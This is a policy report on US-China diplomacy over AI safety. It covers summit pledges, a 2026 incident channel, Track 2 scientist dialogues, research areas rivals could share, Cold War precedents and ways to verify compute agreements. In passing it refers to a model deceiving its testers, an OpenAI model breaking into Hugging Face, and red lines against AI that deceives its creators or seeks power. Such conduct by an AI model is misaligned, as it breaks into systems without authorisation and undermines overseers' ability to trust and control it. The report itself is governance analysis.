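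China had no part in the summit's most practical result. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the leading Western companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Later summits did not bring China into that group. At Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu and 15 other companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

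Two weeks after Bletchley, President Biden and President Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### One round of talks in Geneva

The talks took place six months later, and the two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other technical agencies. China apparently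 put diplomats in charge because it saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done before.

The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of making global rules for AI, which the Americans did not endorse. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

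Neither government has fully explained why a second round did not follow. In August 2024 they agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it had not happened when Biden left office five months later. The mismatch in Geneva probably explains part of the delay, since diplomats who had come to complain about chips had little to gain from another discussion of extreme risks. The reason is clearer after Trump's return, when, according to Geopolitechs, his administration was lukewarm about a safety dialogue and dealt with China mainly over chips and computing power.

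### The nuclear pledge in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

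The pledge is a case of parallel restraint, because each country announced the same policy and neither can inspect the other. Both gave up little by making it, since their leaders had little wish to let a machine make this decision anyway. The pledge does not cover AI that interprets radar data or advises a general, and it would not stop an automated system from accidentally entering a rival's nuclear command network.

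Still, it went further than China had been willing to go in a larger group. Two months earlier, about 60 countries had endorsed a blueprint for military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China had declined. At the next conference in the series, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. The two governments may find it easier to make such promises to each other than to accept a text that dozens of other countries helped write.

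### Beijing announces a dialogue

The next formal step was Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side's omission of this agreement fits a pattern that Liu (2026) describes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine about how the two powers should live together.

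When Fox News asked Trump about AI, he said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said it was "a little hard" to agree on any while the two countries were competing, but that he wanted some anyway. Bessent described a narrower plan to CNBC, saying the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the strongest models.

The new dialogue also has different people in charge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes two standing channels between the countries, one for diplomats and one for the economic and trade teams. Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva, but scholars at Fudan University, citing Reuters, write that the trade teams now handle most AI matters. They attribute this to the fact that those teams meet often and have kept meeting through several quarrels. They also expected the talks to lean towards export controls, but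 that has not happened so far, as the September talks left out chip controls.

A trade channel is a good way to keep the two governments talking, but it is less clearly suited to discussing why a model deceived its testers. The people who understand that will have to come from elsewhere in both governments.

### Two texts from Washington

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned their first AI talks under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place in Manhattan on 20 September, and Bessent proposed the alert system there to Vice-Premier He Lifeng's delegation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of consultations on trade. Stanciuc reported the next day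 that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh item. The American wording below is as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

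| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

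Unlike the May readouts, the two texts agree on the substance. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently count the Manhattan talks as the first.

The difference in vocabulary is mostly a matter of taste. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Taken literally, though, the American text would leave out an ordinary program that goes wrong while defending a military network, which the Chinese text clearly includes. This is unlikely to matter as long as both governments want to use the channel, but it could give an embarrassed official an excuse not to use it.

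The two armed forces also agreed, in the last item on the Chinese list, to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter as much as the channel. If an American military system disabled a Chinese satellite station, military officers would know what had happened, and the Treasury would probably hear about it from them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that military talks were continuing. A memorandum would not by itself make Beijing answer the phone in a crisis, which it has often declined to do.

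Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This rules out an international regulator, but not a direct agreement between two governments, even a demanding one.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the next summit to lead to an exchange of best practices, The Straits Times reported. These would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. That would put the dialogue on the second rung, sharing safety methods. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

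Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. They issued no joint text on AI, so the only sources for what they agreed are three separate accounts.

Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that both presidents wanted people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

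Trump spoke more loosely, telling NBC that he and Xi thought "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later he spoke of "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. On the day he met Xi, Trump had also said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

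The Chinese account mentions AI twice. In Xinhua's readout, which Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi is making a proposal about AI in general, not announcing a joint commitment. In the same readout, Trump calls for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The readout contains nothing about military decisions, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. It does not leave out agreements altogether, since it records an agreed plan to build what both governments call "strategic stability".

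The evidence for the Shenzhen pledge is weaker than for the Lima one, which both governments published. Bessent may still be right, since the Americans also left the AI dialogue out of their own fact sheet in May, and it turned out to be real. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the Shenzhen pledge would work.

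If Bessent's account is right, the new pledge covers much more than the old one, which was only about nuclear weapons. But its wording is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in an attack without controlling it, for example by approving in ten seconds whatever target a machine selects. The pledge would also require little of either government, because neither army is likely to begin a major operation that nobody has ordered. A more realistic danger is a small automated action, such as a defensive program disabling a foreign computer, which few people would call a major military action.

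Xi's sentence may be about something else, but an article published in the week of the summit makes it more plausible that "human control" in Chinese texts includes control of the models themselves, as well as of weapons that use them. In it, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

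### What the public documents leave open

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have published almost none of the details that would make either agreement usable.

- *What counts as an incident.* Neither September text defines it. The American proposal was for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, which is a high bar. Washington could have called the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face a security threat or a dispute between two companies. A Chinese laboratory would have wanted to know either way.
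- *Who staffs the channel.* Public statements do not say, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the summit. The trade teams negotiated it, but they are unlikely to learn first of a failure in a laboratory or a missile unit.
- *What follows an alert.* The government that receives a warning may or may not have to reply, pass it on to its laboratories, or keep it secret. Nor has anyone said what the sender must include. Berkowitz (2026) makes this point in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
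- *What human control means.* The two governments have not published the shared definition that Tianjiao Jiang asked for before the September summit. Bessent's own phrases point in different directions, since "any military decisions" would include thousands of small choices a day, and "major military actions" might include none in a normal year.

Some of this vagueness is useful. Governments might still be negotiating if they had to define an incident first, and officials can start with obvious cases. Operating rules may also exist in secret, since governments do not always publish them for a crisis line. But a warning system depends on people knowing in advance whom to call and what they may say. If those rules don't exist even in private, the governments have so far only stated an intention to set up a channel.

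### The November round and the Miami meeting

According to both September texts, the next exchange in the dialogue was planned for November. As of 17 November the talks were still due, EconoTimes reported, and Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as the occasion for advancing them. There was no public confirmation by 5 December that officials had since held a separate round. They may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working, since both sides have agreed to establish it but neither has publicly described it as working.

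Trump told Fox News that he expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, according to Life.ru's Russian report *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year and their next chance to discuss AI. AI will have to compete for time with trade, as the presidents also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, according to AsiaOne.

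A wider G20 agreement on AI is unlikely because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern the technology. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Washington had cut back the whole agenda. A bilateral agreement seems more likely, perhaps as part of the plan for strategic stability that came out of Shenzhen. The most valuable one would settle routine details: a published contact point in each government, a short list of reportable incidents and a date for the first test of the line.

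### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Other governments have kept some contacts with China open when Washington and Beijing were not talking. At Bletchley, Britain commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China was one of 30 countries that nominated advisers to it. The report belongs on the second rung because it gives both sides a common account of the evidence without requiring either to share secrets or accept restraints.

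The EU and China discussed AI at their high-level digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023 but made no joint commitment on it. France went further on its own, issuing a joint declaration with China on AI and global governance when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. For Chinese developers who sell in Europe, the EU's AI Act probably matters more than the dialogue or the declaration, because it binds them regardless of any diplomatic agreement.

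In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with China's backing, and in July, with American backing, it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution is binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, China voted for them and the United States voted against.

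Several leaders returned to the subject at the UN in September 2026 and called for pacing and coordination. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions as well.

China has also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Beijing wants the headquarters in that city. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the 2026 conference. Many of those countries have no frontier laboratories and little say in how American or Chinese ones behave, so they have good reason to want a forum that includes them. But the United States refuses to take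 part in anything it regards as global governance of AI. A Chinese-led organisation could spread training and safety methods among its members, but it could not pass a warning from an American laboratory to a Chinese one unless Washington changed its position.

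## What unofficial talks and research say rivals can work on together

The US and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but they have published almost nothing about what the talks will cover. American and Chinese experts who do not speak for their governments have been discussing possible topics since at least 2019. Diplomats call these unofficial talks Track 2 and official talks Track 1.

### How unofficial talks are meant to work

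Participants in unofficial talks are usually professors, company researchers, think-tank scholars and former officials. A professor can ask what China would do if an American AI system strayed into its networks, and both governments can ignore the answer if it is awkward. The same question from a diplomat may seem like an admission or an offer. Unofficial talks can also continue while official ones are suspended, and scientists can spend a whole day on a technical question such as how a model deceives its testers.

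Participants pass on what they learn by briefing officials, publishing joint recommendations or joining a government themselves, and they sometimes speak directly with national leaders. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Henry Kissinger, decades out of office, discussed cooperation on AI risks with President Xi in 2023. Unofficial contacts also prepared the way for General Milley's call to reassure his Chinese counterpart in 2020.

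Many Chinese participants have close ties to the state, which helps them pass messages to senior officials, but American listeners often cannot tell a personal opinion from an authorised one. Both sides may also be gathering intelligence. Former American officials argue that official talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That could persuade hawks in Washington to support talks, but it also gives the Chinese side a reason to say little.

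Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue focused on AI and national security since 2019. It has lasted through a pandemic, two changes of American president and the suspension of military contacts in 2022. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in this kind of Track 2 dialogue, discusses the value of continuing to talk despite strategic competition. Sisson and Jiang's proposals for military AI came from participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

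### Five statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. Each meeting has produced a joint statement, and these are the main recommendations:

| Meeting | Main recommendation |
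|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should treat AI safety as a global public good and agree on how to prepare for emergencies |
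| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and the world should set red lines that it can verify |
| London, April 2026 | States should recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and work together to prevent them |

The wording of the spending target comes from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). None of these statements is binding, but some propose detailed enforcement measures. The scientists in Venice suggested that countries could admit AI products to their markets only if the developers complied with global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The London statement asks governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. It calls for a "legal compact" for this because voluntary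 promises are not enough, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The organisers say governments have listened. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement. Zhang Yaqin said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements to make policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Both accounts come from people involved in the dialogues, and neither names a policy that changed.

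The signatories' own companies provide a better test. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing red lines. Two years later his company published GLM-5.2, whose safeguards failed in CAISI's longer cyberattack tests. His signature evidently did not lead to strong safeguards, though this does not prove that the model crossed a red line, since the statement includes no test for deciding that. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was closer to what the London statement recommends, but Z.ai may have been copying its competitor Anthropic, which had restricted Claude Mythos before the scientists met in London.

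Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, but the organisation also works directly with Chinese developers, as it did with Z.ai on a risk framework. An organisation like this can turn a general principle into a test that a company's engineers can run, which scientists meeting every year or so cannot do. Concordia AI has also brought specialists together in Singapore. The summary of one meeting there, *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*, describes perceptions of AI risk around the world as "fundamentally compatible", though institutions in different regions emphasise different risks.

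### Which research is safe to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part:

- *It could make AI more capable everywhere.* Training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it safer, but also more useful.
- *It could help the rival more.* A country that is ahead may give away knowledge that lets the other catch up.
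- *It could expose other secrets.* Researchers who study how AI might attack a power grid may need to know where the grid is weak.
- *It could give the rival a chance to do harm.* For example, a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then judge four areas of research by these risks: verification, or ways to check claims about AI systems; protocols, or written procedures and best practices; infrastructure, such as shared computers and software tools; and evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how safe it is.

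| | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

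Bucknall and colleagues rate no risk in the table above moderate, and they do not advise against any of the four areas. But the ratings are their own judgement, several of them work on such cooperation, and a security agency might be stricter. The study also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. Protocols rank as the safest topic because they mostly contain what both sides already know, so neither side would learn much from many of them.

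A shared definition of an AI incident would be safe and useful. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing one, together with rules on who should report what to whom. Researchers could draft the definition and the rules for the new incident channel.

The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Two laboratories could compare how often their models give false or biased answers without revealing much. Sharing tests of cyberattack ability is riskier, because testers use techniques to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to make its own models stronger. These techniques can be very simple, such as telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved earlier models' results on many tasks.

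### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which China and the United States already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages marked 430 passages by the risk or the kind of rule they discussed, then judged how closely the two countries agreed on each.

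| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
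| Weak | Privacy | Formal risk assessments; disclosure rules; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on ordinary product safety. On capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, the two sides often use similar words to mean different things. American documents measured risk by how much an AI system would help someone build a chemical weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. A Chinese test classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a poison, even if it would help a chemist who phrased the request more cleverly.

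For American policy, the study relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that American policy on standards and national security has changed less than the rhetoric. The Chinese documents they use are also out of date, since China has issued a new version of its governance framework and its laboratories now publish tests for extreme risks. A study done today would probably find more overlap on dangerous capabilities.

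Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss how they test models for abilities that threaten national security. Bucknall and colleagues consider such testing one of the harder areas for cooperation, but governments can agree on which abilities to test for, and what result should cause alarm, without sharing the tests. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Bengio is a co-author of the study with Bucknall. The studies and the scientists' statements therefore come largely from the same group of people, so their agreement is weaker support for cooperation than it appears.

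### Chinese safety research and company promises

Cooperation of this kind requires Chinese researchers who work on the same problems, and there are some. A team at Peking University developed Safe RLHF, a training method that scores a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that developers can improve one without sacrificing the other. Yang Yaodong, who leads alignment research there, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

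Specialists from both countries can also agree on what to study next. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Their priorities include better ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

In 2024 CAICT published voluntary safety commitments, and 17 companies signed in the first round. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments that year, so CAICT's version has more support in China. CAICT's ties to the ministry may give companies a reason to take their promises seriously, but there is little public evidence of how well they have kept them.

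China's leaders have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. Xi's first known mention of the danger was in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that he meant misalignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to count preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful, and cites Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework "as soon as possible". The Party journal's warning in November about AI that develops its own goals supports the hopeful reading. Negotiators should still ask what the other side means by "control" before they put the word in a text.

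### Conflicting advice for the new dialogue

When the two governments announced their dialogue in May 2026, experts offered different designs for it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend regular meetings on cyberattacks, weapons and serious errors by AI in critical infrastructure, where technical experts from both governments would exchange methods. The proposal leaves out negotiation, treaties and even shared norms, at least until the two sides trust each other more. Each country would adopt the precautions it thought sensible, whatever the other did.

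Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* doubts that either government could run such an exchange well, because the officials who can test frontier models are not the ones with power. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has more testing expertise than any other civilian agency in Washington but cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small AI staff. In Beijing, responsibility for AI is split among many ministries, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models. Asia Society therefore expects a mix of technical channels, political supervision and small confidence-building measures to develop over at least one or two years.

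Chinese scholars often prefer a framework centred on the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a detailed case for one. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its writing group came from Chinese institutions. They argue that AI risks cross borders, national rules are fragmented and poorer countries need a voice. They also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the count relies on news reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater media interest.

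| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Asia Society | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Politics and trade intrude on technical talks | Expertise and authority sit in different offices | Fragmented rules that leave countries out |
| Who should meet | Technical experts, with senior officials | Technical, security and diplomatic agencies | All countries, through the UN |
| What should result | Better methods on each side | Working channels and a few narrow agreements | Widely accepted rules and standards |

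MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with Asia Society about what went wrong in Geneva in 2024. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, while Asia Society says both delegations lacked people with real expertise in frontier models. The leading Americans specialised in technology policy, which may explain why one account calls them experts and the other generalists. If Asia Society is right, better Chinese delegates alone would not have saved the talks.

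They also differ on where to begin. Cyberattacks are on MacCarthy and Schonander's first list, and the scientists in London considered them the most urgent danger. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological risks may be easier to start with, because the two governments accuse each other of hacking, and talks on cyberattacks would require them to discuss abilities they use themselves. The US nuclear security agency has tested since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help someone with nuclear weapons, so talks could draw on that experience, though much of it is secret.

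The American and Chinese authors disagree about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the dialogue, while the World Internet Conference report says such measures leave less room for cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out Chinese access to American models, even for defence. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. The London statement, by contrast, calls for giving "validated defenders" early access, without limiting this by country.

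The technical exchange is the most realistic of the three designs, but it may be too modest. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. By September the governments had agreed on the incident channel, though without red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach also excludes any promise to hold back if the other side does. Two developers that would take care only if they trusted each other might need such a promise.

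A UN framework could bring in countries left out of the bilateral talks, but it is unlikely to restrain the leading laboratories soon. The American government rejects global control of AI, and many other governments have different priorities. In consultations before a large international meeting on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

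### What happened in the Cold War

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 claimed that cooperation among scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both blocs. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its admirers often partly credit it for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

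The treaty rested on the idea that defending a country against missiles could make everyone less safe. If one side builds a shield, the other will build more missiles to get through it, and may fear that its rival is preparing to strike first. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Soviet participants were sceptical, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when the Americans put it to him at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Five years later the two countries agreed to limit themselves to two missile defence sites each.

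Historians and political scientists disagree about how much Pugwash contributed. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that Soviet scientists learned from these contacts and helped change their leaders' minds. Others put more weight on the Soviet leaders' own interests. The Soviet missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and in 1969 the United States decided to build a more advanced one. The physicist Andrei Sakharov urged Soviet leaders in 1967 to accept limits on missile defence, but he worked in secret on nuclear weapons and could have reached that view without foreign contacts. The scientists probably supplied an argument that leaders took up once it suited them. If so, unofficial talks on AI can prepare an agreement but cannot make a government want one.

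A government may be willing to share some safety technology directly with a rival, as the history of nuclear locks shows. Permissive action links prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared their basic design with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. It is less clear how much the Soviet Union relied on this information, since it also developed its own controls. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, partly because it worried that explaining the newer devices would reveal too much about American warheads.

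AI safety methods vary in the same way. An American lab could explain how it removes dangerous biological information from its training data without revealing much about how it builds its best models. It would be far more reluctant to share a monitoring system that depends on the inner workings of those models, even if that system would do more to keep a Chinese model under control.

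## How either side could check that the other keeps an agreement

An American laboratory that shares a safety method with a Chinese rival gains a little safety even if it distrusts everything else the rival does, but a promise to hold back achieves little if the other side breaks its own. Suppose Washington and Beijing both want to stop training more powerful models for a year, provided the other does too, but neither can see inside the other's data centres. A government that stops while its rival secretly continues falls behind and hardly reduces the danger, since the rival's model could still escape control. Both may therefore refuse an agreement that both want. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, countries might refuse even to regulate their own companies unless they can see their rivals behaving similarly.

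Verification does not have to catch every violation, but it has to make cheating a bad bet.

### When cheating does not pay

Let g be what a government gains from cheating if nobody finds out, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the chance that this happens. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pL. It does not pay if this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

**p ≥ g/(g + L)**

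Suppose a side gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. It then expects to lose by cheating whenever the chance of detection is above g/(g + L). With invented values of 10 for g and 40 for L, this threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so a fairly poor inspection system would be enough. The threshold rises as the gain grows and falls as the loss grows.

| Gain from undetected cheating (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
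|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 80% |

A gain of 360 represents the case where a government expects a secret project to give it lasting dominance. Few inspection systems could be relied on to catch such a project nine times out of ten. In the bottom row, the gain is modest but the penalty is weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists penalties that range from sanctions to cyber or physical attacks. Most of these also hurt the country that imposes them, so a cheater may doubt that they will be used.

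Late discovery also weakens the penalty, because a government that has already finished its secret model can keep it. Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught cheating. An intelligence agency that can find almost any hidden site won't deter a rival that thinks the agency can't find them, but revealing how it finds them would help the rival hide them.

### What inspectors would have to establish

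Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, divide the task into four checks:

- Developers trained and used their models as they declared.
- Those models comply with the rules.
- Known data centres do no undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 15% of hidden data centres, a cheater would build a hidden data centre. The system would then have only a 15% chance of catching the cheater, which is below the threshold even in the easy case above.

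Each side can use several methods for the same check, though. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. If six independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one would expose it is 74%. Full independence is unlikely, since one competent security service would work against informers, interviews and foreign spies simultaneously.

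### Counting the chips

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It relies on AI chips being expensive and specialised, and on frontier training needing thousands of them. The parties would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

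A register of new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need and only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could track each chip from the factory to a data centre. They would need access to chip factories in China as well as in Taiwan and South Korea.

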